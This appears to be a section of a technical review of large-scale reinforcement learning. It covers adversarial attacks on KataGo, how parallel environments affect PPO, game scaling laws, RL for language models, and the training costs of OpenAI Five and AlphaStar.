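The defended programs were good at stopping attacks they had trained against. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but a newly trained one found a variation that worked. To a person, the variations looked alike and were equally easy to avoid. Because changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An agent may explore too little when its opponent is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way.

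### What the Go attacks imply for Dota and StarCraft

OpenAI Five trained similarly to KataGo, playing only its current self and past versions. Unlike KataGo, it could not search ahead, an ability that makes attacks harder. The ten-game winning streak in the Arena resembles the attacks on KataGo, since the players steered matches into situations the agent handled badly. But those players were skilled, and nobody showed that a weak team could beat OpenAI Five with a trick. The players also could not run its network on positions of their choice, as the Go attackers could. The Arena results therefore do not rule out an exploit that takes less skill, like the kind found in Go.

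AlphaStar had better protection because its main exploiters played almost the same role as the Go attackers. Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues like AlphaStar's may be more robust than ordinary self-play, although neither Go study tested this. AlphaStar's main exploiters did become less successful as training went on.

Each AlphaStar exploiter trained for at most 4 billion timesteps before it started again, about 2% of what a main agent processed over the whole run. By comparison, the successful attacks on defended versions of KataGo generally used between 5% and 26% of the defender's computation. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first measures experience and the second measures computation, and because AlphaStar's exploiters had a head start from human games. Even so, the exploiters' failures show only that AlphaStar had become hard to exploit with a small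 amount of training. A stronger test would freeze the final agent and train a new opponent against it for much longer.

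## Later experiments that varied the amount of parallel experience

OpenAI and DeepMind never compared small and large numbers of parallel simulators by training agents with each until they stopped improving. Later researchers came closer to this comparison by using simpler games and simulated robots, thousands of which can run on a single GPU.

Most of these experiments run PPO in rounds. In each round, many separate copies of the game or task (environments) each run for a fixed number of timesteps (the rollout length). The learner then splits the data into minibatches, takes one gradient step on each, and usually goes through the whole set several times before the next round. A minibatch corresponds to a batch in OpenAI Five, and the data from one round corresponds roughly to what OpenAI Five collected between two published versions of its policy.

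The outcome of such a comparison depends on what stays fixed. A system with more environments goes through fewer rounds of policy updates if total experience is equal. If the number of rounds is equal instead, it collects more experience, and any improvement may come from the extra data alone.

### More games or longer stretches of play

Mayor and colleagues varied the number of parallel environments while keeping total experience fixed. They trained PPO on ten Atari games for 100 million timesteps, with five runs per setting. By default, each round collected 128 timesteps from each of 8 environments. Agents scored higher when each round collected 8 timesteps from each of 128 environments, even though both settings used 1,024 timesteps per round and about 98,000 rounds.

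The researchers attribute this gain to variety, since the wider arrangement reached more of the situations that occur in each game. The amount of data cannot explain it. The wider arrangement did better even though the learner had only 8 timesteps of play to work with, a disadvantage because it had to rely more on its value estimate.

Collecting more experience in each round also raised scores, even though it left time for fewer updates. Adding environments helped more than lengthening the rollouts. The same pattern appeared in two games with computer-generated levels and in simulated robot tasks.

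More environments also made it safer to reuse data. By default, training went through each round's data four times, and more passes lowered the scores. Doubling the number of environments fully offset the harm from eight passes. This makes it more plausible that less varied data caused part of the slowdown in OpenAI's reuse test, which had also removed machines that played games.

The networks trained with more environments had fewer inactive units and smaller weights, so they showed fewer signs of the plasticity loss that may have held back OpenAI Five. But these are correlations, and 100 million timesteps may be too few to show where the Atari agents would have stopped improving. The benefit also depends on the algorithm, since PQN, a value-based method that collects data in the same way, gained little from extra environments.

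### Why PPO can stop improving

Beukman and colleagues explain how too little data per round can keep an agent at a low level, however long it trains. They treat each round as one step of a noisy search for the best policy. The step size is how far the policy moves, and the noise comes from judging the policy on a limited sample of play.

They compare this with finding the lowest point of a bowl when every measurement of the slope contains a random error. For the bowl and the errors they use, the typical distance from the bottom after a long search works out as

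distance = 1.5 × √( η / ((1 − η)·n) )

where η is the step size and n is the number of measurements averaged for each step. With a step size of 0.1 and one measurement per step, the search ends up wandering about 0.5 from the bottom. Cutting the step size to 0.01 reduces this to 0.15, but the search then approaches the bottom about a tenth as fast. Averaging four measurements reduces it to 0.25 without slowing the approach, at four times the cost per step.

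PPO behaved similarly when Beukman and colleagues trained it to move 512 differently shaped simulated robots. With a weak limit on how far the policy could move, performance stalled even though the policy kept changing by large amounts. When the researchers tightened the limit on a stalled agent, it immediately began improving again and reached the level of agents trained with the tighter limit from the start. When they loosened the limit on a good agent, its performance dropped to the level of the stalled agents. These switches are strong evidence that the size of the policy's steps caused the plateau, because the network and the task stayed the same.

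One remedy is to take smaller steps, by keeping the policy closer to an earlier version or making fewer passes over the data. The other is to collect more data per round, which reduces the noise. Adding environments does both, because each round then contains more data while PPO still limits how far the policy moves in that round. The policy therefore moves less per unit of experience.

The best setting depends on how long training will last. The researchers measured the number of timesteps collected per unit of change in the policy. Agents learned quickly but stalled early when this number was low, and were still improving at the end of training when it was high. The best value rose with the training budget, so a short test can favor a setting that would do worse in a long run. OpenAI's week-long tests in Dota 2 could have had this problem.

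### A million environments

Beukman and colleagues tested the explanation at scale in Kinetix, a large collection of randomly generated physics puzzles. With the usual 2,048 environments, agents stopped improving before ten billion timesteps, and their performance later declined. With 1,048,576 environments on 128 GPUs, agents kept improving up to a trillion timesteps and reached a much higher level.

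Each environment played 256 timesteps per round, so the largest system collected about 268 million timesteps before each policy change. It therefore reached a trillion timesteps in about 3,700 rounds, while the usual system took about 19,000 rounds to reach ten billion. The largest system produced the stronger agent with far fewer policy changes.

OpenAI Five was in a similar range. At its peak it collected about 94 million timesteps per published version, and its 45,000 years of match time amount to roughly ten trillion timesteps. If the same explanation applies to Dota 2, OpenAI's large fleet may have helped the agent avoid an early plateau in addition to speeding up training.

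The Kinetix result does not show that the games have to run at the same time. With 8,192 environments, cutting the learning rate to a fifth also avoided the early plateau, but training was then too slow to reach the largest amounts of experience. In the robot experiments, tuning the learning rate had not been enough to compensate for a weak limit on how far the policy could move. Beukman and colleagues also note that a small system could imitate a large one exactly by storing several rollouts before each update, though this would need more storage and far more time. Collecting more data per round can therefore raise the plateau, and running the games in parallel makes collecting that much data practical.

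Beukman and colleagues ran each Kinetix setting only three times. The largest system also screened more puzzles when selecting its training tasks, but a separate test showed that the extra screening alone did not prevent stalling. They analyzed only tasks with frequent rewards, and none involved competitive self-play. In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, an agent might also stall because it has forgotten how to beat an old strategy, and smaller or more accurate steps might not fix that.

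### When more environments did not help

Two years earlier, Singla, Agarwal and Pathak (2024) had reported in *SAPG* that PPO's performance stopped rising beyond a certain batch size, although better results were possible. They attributed this to thousands of copies of a robot following the same policy. Most copies choose actions close to the policy's average, so many produce nearly the same data.

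Their method, SAPG, divided 24,576 environments among six policies. Five explored independently, and the sixth learned from its own data and a sample of theirs, with a correction because different policies had collected that sample. The table shows the average number of successes per episode in three tasks for a robot arm with a hand, after about 20 billion timesteps. The middle column gives results for separate policies trained side by side, with copies of the best regularly replacing the worst.

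| Task | One PPO policy | Separate policies | SAPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object and holding it at a target | 1.3 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Throwing an object into a bucket | 16.8 | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| Turning an object to a target position | 2.9 | 23.2 | 38.6 |

When all six policies learned from all the data, results were much worse, possibly because the policies became alike. AlphaStar's league also had to avoid losing variety among its agents, though there the concern was variety of opponents.

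Beukman and colleagues later found that much of PPO's apparent limit came from the minibatch size. *SAPG* had increased the minibatch with the number of environments, from the simulator's usual 16,384 timesteps to 98,304, without changing the learning rate. On the robot-arm tasks, each round contained 393,216 timesteps and the learner went through them twice, so it took only 8 gradient steps per round, compared with 48 at the usual minibatch size.

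With the minibatch size back at 16,384, PPO improved greatly and benefited more from extra environments. SAPG also improved, but its lead over PPO shrank. The original experiments therefore do not show that PPO cannot use so many environments, though duplication may explain the remaining lead.

Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the minibatch size fixed and adding more minibatches as the number of environments grows. OpenAI Five instead used a larger batch for each gradient step as it added optimizer GPUs. This kept the machines busy, but the evidence from Beukman and colleagues suggests that OpenAI Five may have learned less from each timestep.

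Parallel environments also produce redundant experience when they all start at the same time. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has 100 timesteps to stack one cube on another. If all copies of the environment start together and each round of data collection covers 25 timesteps, one round contains only the beginning of the task and another only the end. As the learner moves from one part of the task to the next, it forgets what it learned about the others. Starting the copies at different points in the task puts every part of it into every round.

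The researchers measured how long training took to reach a success rate of 70%. When the environments ran in step, using more than about 1,024 of them did not speed up training any further on the cube task. On another task, in which a humanoid robot carries a box, training became much slower at 6,144 environments. With staggered starts, training on both tasks kept getting faster up to the largest numbers tested, which were above 6,000.

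Staggering mattered mainly for short rollouts. In the cube task, it raised the final reward after 100 million timesteps from 0.62 to 0.74 with rollouts of 8 timesteps, but made no difference with rollouts of 16. It also helped little when humanoid robots learned to walk, because they fell at different times and so became staggered on their own.

OpenAI Five uploaded data in pieces of 256 timesteps from games that averaged 20,000 timesteps, so it could have had this problem if all its games had started together. But its games varied in length and its machines did not wait for one another, so the games were probably at different stages at any given time.

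| Study | Environments | Basis of comparison | Effect of more environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor and colleagues | 8 and 128 | Equal total timesteps and data per round | Higher scores |
| Beukman and colleagues, Kinetix | 2,048 to 1,048,576 | Performance as experience accumulates | Later and higher plateau |
| Singla and colleagues | Up to 24,576 | Final performance of PPO | Gains stop, partly because of minibatch size |
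| Bharthulwar and colleagues | Up to more than 6,000 | Time to 70% success | Faster, but only up to a point if copies run in step |

The results conflict mainly over whether PPO stops benefiting from extra environments, and the minibatch test resolves much of that conflict. The remaining differences are partly due to the groups measuring different things. With more environments, a system can take longer to reach 70% success and still end up with a better agent, which the timing experiments would not reveal.

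### Scaling laws for games

Other studies examined how much stronger an agent becomes with more computing power, a larger network or more total experience. Most did not isolate the effect of the number of parallel games.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero agents on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He varied the board size and the amount of computation. Elo ratings rose smoothly with the logarithm of training computation, at the same rate for every board size, so he could calculate in advance how much computation an agent would need to reach a given skill level on a given board.

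Jones suggests that each agent behaves as if it had a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its computation, and that the agent that picks the better strategy wins. Under this model, an agent with twice its opponent's computation has the best strategy and wins two-thirds of the time. He also found that an agent could make up for less training by searching further ahead during a game, which OpenAI Five and AlphaStar could not do.

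Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, also varied network size, using the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Playing strength rose steadily with both network size and computation, at similar rates in the two games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that a scaling law like this lets researchers choose the best network size for a computing budget before training begins.

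These results are relevant because the agents learned through self-play and still improved predictably. But in board games both players see the whole board, and AlphaZero's search helps it avoid mistakes, so the results are weaker evidence about games with hidden information.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, separated network size from experience, and one of their games was one-on-one Dota 2. They trained agents with LSTMs of 8 to 4,096 units for between 13.6 and 82.6 billion timesteps, using fresh data and no reuse. Game scores do not rise smoothly with skill, so they measured an agent by I, the least computation with which a network of any size could reach the same performance. Their results fit

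I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

where N is the number of parameters, E is the amount of experience, and the other symbols are constants fitted for each game. More experience shrinks only the term with E. If the two terms are equal, even unlimited experience can do no more than halve their sum, and further progress needs a larger network. A plateau can therefore come from the size of the network, and adding simulators will not remove it.

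For Dota 2, the fitted constants imply that a compute budget 100 times larger calls for a network about 33 times larger but only about three times as much experience, compared with the 13 or 14 times that Zheng and colleagues found for Starpilot and Craftax. Hilton, Tang and Schulman warn against relying on their exact exponents, partly because they used snapshots from the same runs instead of a separate run for each budget.

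In Dota 2, TrueSkill followed the same law at first but departed from it at higher ratings. The researchers suspected that their agents were approaching the highest skill this family of networks could reach. They also estimated that a very large network would need five billion timesteps to learn what a person could learn in 50 to 500 hours, which is 100 to 1,000 times as much experience.

Long delays between actions and rewards add to that need. In an artificial task based on recognizing handwritten digits, they made the learner share credit for each reward among more and more past actions. The number of timesteps it needed followed a straight line:

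timesteps needed = a + b × (length of the delay)

where a and b depend on the network and the target accuracy. This fits the larger noise scales of longer games, but the digits appeared independently of one another, so the learner did not have to explore or carry out a plan, as a Dota 2 player must.

Zheng and colleagues found smooth improvement in their two single-player games when they measured performance by Elo rating instead of score. They let two agents play the same levels and counted the higher score as a win. Ten times the computation added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough to win about 80% and 78% of levels. In each game, their largest run ended about 80 points below the scaling law's prediction.

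In Craftax, that run reached 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published agent. It used 135 billion timesteps instead of 4 billion, and its network size and number of environments were chosen based on the smaller experiments. The result therefore illustrates what a larger, well-planned budget can do, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from experience alone.

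At one stage in Craftax, a small network overtook a larger one as the budget grew. The agents were learning to enter a dungeon, which brought more reward, and stopped fighting enemies, a skill they had already learned. Because they were replacing one skill with another, a larger network had little advantage, and the smaller one could be trained on more data with the same computation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there may be no single scaling law that holds for every environment.

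### The same questions in language models

Reinforcement learning for language models has raised these questions again at large scale. The model is the policy, each token it writes is an action, and a grader scores the finished answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that generating data is the main bottleneck when answers run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, as running long games was for OpenAI.

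Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, reported the ScaleRL experiments, in which larger batches started more slowly but levelled off higher. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) sets out, they described each training run by the curve

r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r is the performance after computation C, r₀ is the starting performance, and A is the level at which the curve flattens. C_mid is the amount of computation needed for half the total improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula separates the speed of learning from the final level, which a single measurement partway through training cannot do.

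In an invented example with r₀ = 0 and B = 1, small batches have a final level of 0.60 and reach half of it after one unit of computation. Large batches have a final level of 0.70 and reach half of it after two units. After one unit, small batches lead by 0.30 to 0.23. The curves cross at five units, so anyone who stopped after four would choose small batches, even though large batches lead by 0.58 to 0.55 after ten.

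OpenAI's batch-size tests in Dota 2 match the early part of this pattern, since training with larger batches made less progress per unit of computation. The tests ended too early to show whether the curves would have crossed.

The language-model evidence also has limits. The final level A comes from fitting a curve, and three repeated runs gave a margin of about 0.02, so small differences in A mean little. Runs with small batches stopped improving early on separate tests while still improving on problems like those used in training, so where a plateau appears can depend on the test. Khatri and colleagues also found a large benefit from network size, as a larger model passed a smaller one's performance with a sixth of the computation for reinforcement learning.

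Stale data has also become a problem again. In 2025, Fu, Gao and colleagues introduced AReaL, a system that generates answers and trains the model without making either process wait for the other. *Relax* (2026), which describes a similar system, reports a speedup of up to 2.77 times for AReaL. That is close to the nearly threefold gain OpenAI measured when it ran Dota 2 games and learning asynchronously.

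AReaL uses a version of PPO designed for older data. Beukman and colleagues trace this version to the modified algorithm of Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman. OpenAI's staleness results came from ordinary PPO, so they are a poor guide to how much staleness newer systems can tolerate.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes between staleness that builds up while a model generates an answer and staleness that builds up while the finished answer waits for the learner. In Dota 2, OpenAI had reduced the first kind by sending games in short pieces, and had deliberately added the second in its queue test. In the language-model experiments, the researchers discarded some of the stalest answers, with the number depending on how full the queue was. The model performed better on mathematics problems than when it trained on every answer, and the system kept most of the speed gained from asynchronous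 training.

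## Whether such large budgets were needed

Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind tried to find the smallest budget that would have worked. OpenAI had expected the Dota 2 project to need new algorithms, but concluded that it had mostly needed more computing power. DeepMind also credited general-purpose learning methods, but put more weight on human data and the league.

### What the developers concluded

When OpenAI presented its five-player agent in June 2018, it wrote that long-term planning had emerged "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". Many researchers had thought that long games would require hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of an agent sets goals lasting minutes and another chooses actions to achieve them.

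OpenAI Five had no such layers. OpenAI ran ordinary PPO with a discount factor γ closer to 1, so that distant rewards counted for more. The delay after which a reward counts for half is

half-life ≈ 0.133 seconds × 0.693 / (1 − γ)

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 lengthened the half-life of future rewards from 46 seconds to about five minutes. According to OpenAI, the longest half-life in the original PPO experiments was half a second, so PPO worked with a half-life about 600 times as long.

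In April 2019, OpenAI wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale" and that it had not run into any fundamental limits on performance. In the same announcement, it reported that agents with 25 heroes were learning too slowly to reach professional level, which is hard to reconcile with having found no such limits. OpenAI had not found the cause, but suggested that the network was too small, the opponents were poorly matched, or the new heroes needed more training.

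Berner and colleagues conjectured that their methods could solve any continuous game between two teams with opposed interests, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel. Compared with AlphaGo, they used batches 50 to 150 times as large, a network 20 times as large, and 25 times the training time. They say they settled many details of the system, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests. They therefore studied scale more than any other factor, and could not say how much some of the others mattered.

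DeepMind called AlphaStar strong evidence that general-purpose techniques can work in complex environments with several actors, and expected them to apply in many other domains. But it reported that many existing reinforcement-learning methods were ineffective in StarCraft II because the game has so many possible actions, and that it needed a new algorithm to learn from older games. It considered the exploiters the key idea of the league.

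The companies' conclusions conflict over StarCraft II. OpenAI's conjecture should cover the game, because it has two opposed sides and DeepMind ran 192,000 matches of it at once. But DeepMind thought there was almost no chance of finding successful StarCraft II strategies without prior knowledge.

The experiments do not settle the disagreement, because DeepMind's test without human data was about a thousandth as long as OpenAI Five's training and based its reward only on wins and losses. Neither company tried OpenAI's method on StarCraft II at full scale, so a detailed reward and far more play might have replaced the human games.

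### How Dota 2 shaped OpenAI's belief in scaling

OpenAI's developers described their work as scaling even before they had a strong five-player agent. In *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, a 2017 Y Combinator interview, the developer Szymon Sidor said that most of the work was engineering, because the team was trying to scale algorithms it had already implemented.

After the five-player result, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman wrote in *Reinforcement Learning Progress* that reinforcement learning could solve extremely hard problems given enough computing power and "a really good simulated environment". He reported that new agents beat two-week-old ones in 90% to 95% of games. Later in 2018, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, also credited large-scale reinforcement learning, according to Martin's *Reinforcement Learning ‘Really Works’ for AI Against Pro Gamers, OpenAI Trailblazer Says*.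 He was speaking at a conference held by Nvidia, which made the project's GPUs.

Greg Brockman described the project's influence most directly in a 2025 podcast interview, Cheeky Pint's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the scaling hypothesis*. He said OpenAI first noticed that scale drives progress during the Dota project, and had not set out to prove it. Two researchers began by training a small agent on 16 processor cores. By his account, they doubled the number of cores every week and performance doubled too.

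Brockman gave the same account in 2026 during the court case between Elon Musk and Altman over OpenAI. According to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026), he said the team had kept expecting the gains to taper off, but they never did.

His account is good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders took from the project, but weaker evidence of how performance depends on scale. It is one person's recollection from years later, and he did not say how he measured performance. Going from 16 cores to the 60,000 used for the 2017 bot takes about twelve doublings, which would take three months at one doubling a week. During that time, the team was also fixing and improving the system, and the agents were training for longer.

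OpenAI's controlled tests on the five-player game found smaller gains. An eightfold increase in batch size made early training 2.5 times as fast, which works out to a factor of about 1.36 per doubling.

Another story from the Cheeky Pint interview shows how much the developers' own work could matter, since more training helped only after people had noticed what was missing from the training games. At the 2017 world championship, the one-on-one bot lost a game to a professional who used an item it had never trained against. The team stayed up until 4 a.m. to add the item and restart training. The new bot learned to bait opponents into attacking it but played the start of the game badly, so the developers combined it with the old bot. The combined bot beat the best player in the world.

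Irpan (2018), an outside researcher, also changed his mind. He had expected long games to need more than PPO, and had credited hardware and software about equally for progress in AI. He shifted to 60-40 in favor of hardware. OpenAI's skill curves showed no sign of levelling off, so he thought the agent would keep improving with more training, and he gave it an even chance of beating a professional team that August. The agent lost, but continued training, along with a larger network and other changes, later made it strong enough to beat OG.

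Irpan also suggested that the data the agent received made teamwork easier to learn. The five networks did not send each other messages, but each received detailed information about its teammates. If a teammate's mana fell and a spell became unavailable, the network could infer that the teammate had just cast that spell. OpenAI therefore did not need scale to solve the communication problem that human players face.

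### What AlphaStar cost

AlphaStar's final run used 384 of Google's TPU devices for 44 days, or 1,056 hours. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* priced these at the public rate of $8 an hour:

384 × $8 × 1,056 = $3,244,032

Google owned both the chips and DeepMind, so this figure is what an outsider would have paid, not what the run cost DeepMind. It also leaves out the 50,400 processor cores that ran the matches. The matches used about 53 million core-hours, so each cent per core-hour would add about $530,000. Earlier experiments, failed runs and salaries would add more.

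Dividing the bill by agent and by time shows where the money went. The calculations below use the same price throughout.

| Part of AlphaStar's training | TPU cost at $8 an hour |
|---|---|
| One agent, 44 days | $270,336 |
| Three main agents, 44 days | $811,008 |
| Nine exploiters, 44 days | $2,433,024 |
| All twelve agents, first 27 days | $1,990,656 |
| All twelve agents, last 17 days | $1,253,376 |

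Three-quarters of the bill was for training exploiters, which never played against people. If Han and colleagues are right that the league exploiters were unnecessary, a team could have saved about $1.6 million by leaving out all six. In DeepMind's small experiments, however, league exploiters made the main agents stronger.

The imitation policy already ranked above 84% of players before self-play began. The last 17 days of training took AlphaStar from the top 0.5% of players to the top 0.2%, although its rating at the start of that period was probably too low. Most of the self-play budget therefore went into making a good player exceptional.

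Reports of how much experience this money bought are less reliable. Fortune (2019) wrote that the system played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft during the 44 days. DeepMind had given that figure for the January version, whose agents each played "up to 200 years" over 14 days, as bit-tech correctly reported. A single main agent in the final run played an estimated 1,100 or 2,200 years, so Fortune's figure makes the program look at least five times as efficient as it was.

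Berner and colleagues break down OpenAI Five's costs by type of work but do not give a total in dollars. Its 80,000 to 172,800 CPUs, running for 180 days, would have used about 350 to 750 million core-hours, or 6 to 14 times as many as AlphaStar. At an illustrative price of one cent per core-hour, running the games would have cost $3.5 million to $7.5 million. Running the games accounted for about 30% of the total cost, so the whole run would have cost roughly $12 million to $25 million. This estimate depends on the assumed price, but it suggests that OpenAI Five cost several times as much as AlphaStar.

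### Thousands of years of play

OpenAI acknowledged in April 2019 that its results came "at the cost of massive amounts of experience", which can be impractical to collect outside a game or simulation. It called reducing that amount a next challenge for reinforcement learning.

A person who plays eight hours a day for ten years accumulates about 3.3 years of play. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of match time is about 13,500 times as much, even without counting each hero separately. An AlphaStar main agent played about 330 or 660 times as much as that person, and also trained on human games.

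These ratios exaggerate the difference in learning ability. A new human player can ask others for advice, and already knows that low health is dangerous and that five attackers usually beat one. OpenAI Five started with random parameters and had to learn these facts from rewards. Still, Hilton, Tang and Schulman estimated that even a very large network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn one-on-one Dota 2.

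Poor sample efficiency also makes it harder to adapt to changes in the game. In TechTalks (2019), AI researcher Stephen Merity criticized OpenAI Five's models as less flexible than human professionals, who have to cope with changes to their characters' abilities at inconvenient times. OpenAI moved to the latest version of Dota 2 eight days before playing OG. In that time, the agent could play about 2,000 years of games at its average rate, while a person could read a list of the changes and practise for a week.

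Needing a large amount of simulated experience may not matter much to a game company or an AI laboratory if the experience is cheap to generate. OpenAI could collect 250 years of play a day because Dota 2 runs on ordinary processors and losing a match has no consequences. With physical robots, 1,000 machines working day and night would take 45 years to collect the 45,000 years of experience that OpenAI Five used in total.

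OpenAI pointed to its robotic hand as a reason not to give up on such tasks. It used Rapid to train a policy for turning a block with the hand, entirely in simulation, and then ran the policy on a real robot. The training randomly varied the simulated conditions so that the policy would tolerate differences between simulation and reality. Martin reports that Sutskever said the idea worked very well.

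The robotic hand shows that a simulator need not be exact, but someone still has to build one that covers what matters. With Dota 2, the training environment doesn't differ from the real one, because the agent trains in the same game it will play against people. When AlphaStar appeared, The Register noted that it had seen no evidence of strategies learned in StarCraft working in the real world. But DeepMind's claim was about its methods, and the robotic hand supports a similar claim for OpenAI's methods.

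Both teams also replaced some exploration with human knowledge. In Dota 2, OpenAI Five's heroes bought items according to rules that OpenAI had originally written by hand for a scripted bot. Berner and colleagues note that AlphaStar used statistics from human games for comparable decisions, such as the order of buildings. People therefore supplied part of each system's long-term economic plan, where trial and error gives the slowest feedback. Without this help, the budgets would probably have had to be larger.

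### Smaller budgets in the same games

Earlier versions of the two agents show how strong an agent could become with less training. They are better comparisons than agents for other games, because the teams used similar methods and tested them against people. The computing figures for Dota 2 come from OpenAI and from Berner and colleagues, and cover only the optimizers.

| Version of OpenAI Five | Computing (petaflop/s-days) | Results against people |
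|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 11 | Won two of its first three games against an amateur team (93rd percentile), and the same against a semi-professional team (99th percentile) |
| 5 August 2018 | 35 | Beat a team of commentators and a former professional 2–1 |
| 13 April 2019 | 770 | Beat the world champions 2–0 |

The first version needed only about a seventieth of the computing used by the last, but could already compete with players in the top 1%. However, its task was easier, because OpenAI's rules in June still excluded wards, which reveal parts of the map, and the monster Roshan. Three games are also too few to show which side was better. Still, the results suggest that most of OpenAI's computing went into improving from the level of very good amateurs to that of world champions.

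OpenAI also ran a low-budget experiment in the one-on-one game. It used 4,500 processor cores and 16 GPUs, compared with 60,000 cores and 256 GPUs for its main one-on-one bot, and rewarded the agent only for winning. The agent reached a TrueSkill of 70, about the level of semi-professionals, while the best bot reached 90. The agent had both less hardware and a less informative reward, so the 20-point gap cannot be attributed to either one alone.

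In StarCraft II, the January version of AlphaStar used 16 TPUs per agent for 14 days. At $8 per TPU-hour, each agent cost about $43,000, a sixth of the cost of each final agent. The January version won its first ten games against professionals, but it played only one race on one map, under looser limits than the final version. The final version's larger budget went partly toward greater strength and partly toward handling a harder version of the game.

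Much smaller projects have fallen well short of that level. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes agents that learned from human games and then from playing the built-in bots, without self-play or a league. Training took several days on limited hardware and covered a single map. All three reinforcement-learning experiments clearly improved on imitation, and the agents could compete with some of the built-in bots. One trained only against the "easy" bot was moderately effective against the "hard" one. AlphaStar's imitation policy alone beat the stronger "elite" bot about nine times out of ten.

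Han and colleagues at Tencent worked at a scale between these projects and DeepMind's, producing new experience at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. They concluded that copying AlphaStar's methods faithfully cannot succeed with so much less computing, and that their own additions were necessary. This supports the view that DeepMind's methods needed a large budget, but not that all methods do.

Several of Han and colleagues' additions, such as a lighter network and better use of the human games, would be useful at any scale. Others brought in more human knowledge, including hand-written rules that guided the agent's search for strategies. Their budget was therefore smaller partly because people did work that AlphaStar had done by playing more games. Han and colleagues also trained only one of the three races, so part of the difference in budget comes from the smaller task.

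### Why other games are poor guides to cost

Self-play has produced excellent players of other games with much less computation. KataGo became superhuman at Go with a small fraction of AlphaZero's hardware, and Pluribus trained on a single server and then beat professionals at six-player poker. However, these results are only weak evidence of how much computation Dota 2 or StarCraft II needed.

One reason is that the amount of experience in a game varies. The table gives estimates of how much play four agents used, based on their training figures and the typical length of a game.

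| Agent | Training games | Decisions per game | Total decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (backgammon) | 200,000 | 50 to 60 | about 11 million |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 44 million | about 80 | about 3.5 billion |
| AlphaStar, one main agent | about 60 or 120 million | about 1,600 | about 95 or 190 billion |
| OpenAI Five | about 530 million | about 20,000 | about 10 trillion |

OpenAI Five played about 12 times as many games as AlphaZero but made about 3,000 times as many decisions. The decision counts are not directly comparable, because AlphaZero examined many possible continuations before each move, while OpenAI Five ran its network once per decision. Nearly every chess move also matters, whereas OpenAI Five spent many timesteps on routine walking or waiting.

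A faster simulator can greatly reduce the compute needed for training without making the agent learn any better. If computing one frame of Dota 2 takes a millisecond and applying one chess move takes 100 nanoseconds, a processor can apply 10,000 moves in the time it takes to compute one frame. An agent trained with little compute on a fast game may therefore have used as many samples as one trained with much more compute on a slow game. The same applies to Kinetix, where 128 GPUs could run a million small physics puzzles at once.

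Search shifts some computation from training to play. AlphaZero, KataGo and Pluribus all look ahead when choosing an action, so they can correct some mistakes left over from training. Jones found in Hex that more search can make up for less training. Comparing only training budgets leaves out the extra computation that search needs for every move. Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar searched this way. Both had to act within a fraction of a second in games with many hidden details and thousands of possible actions, which makes looking ahead much harder.

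AlphaStar also began with about 20 years of recorded human play, which DeepMind did not have to generate. In DeepMind's small experiments, the agent trained without human games was far weaker. Counting only self-play therefore understates the resources needed to repeat AlphaStar's approach in a game without such an archive.

Better algorithms and designs can reduce the computing needed, but the reduction is hard to identify unless the game and the target strength stay the same. Rerun nearly meets that condition. It surpassed OpenAI Five in the same game with less than a fifth of the optimizer computing, but it relied on a design that OpenAI had developed while training OpenAI Five. Later projects have the same advantage over both OpenAI and DeepMind, since they start with the knowledge that the problem can be solved and which methods worked.
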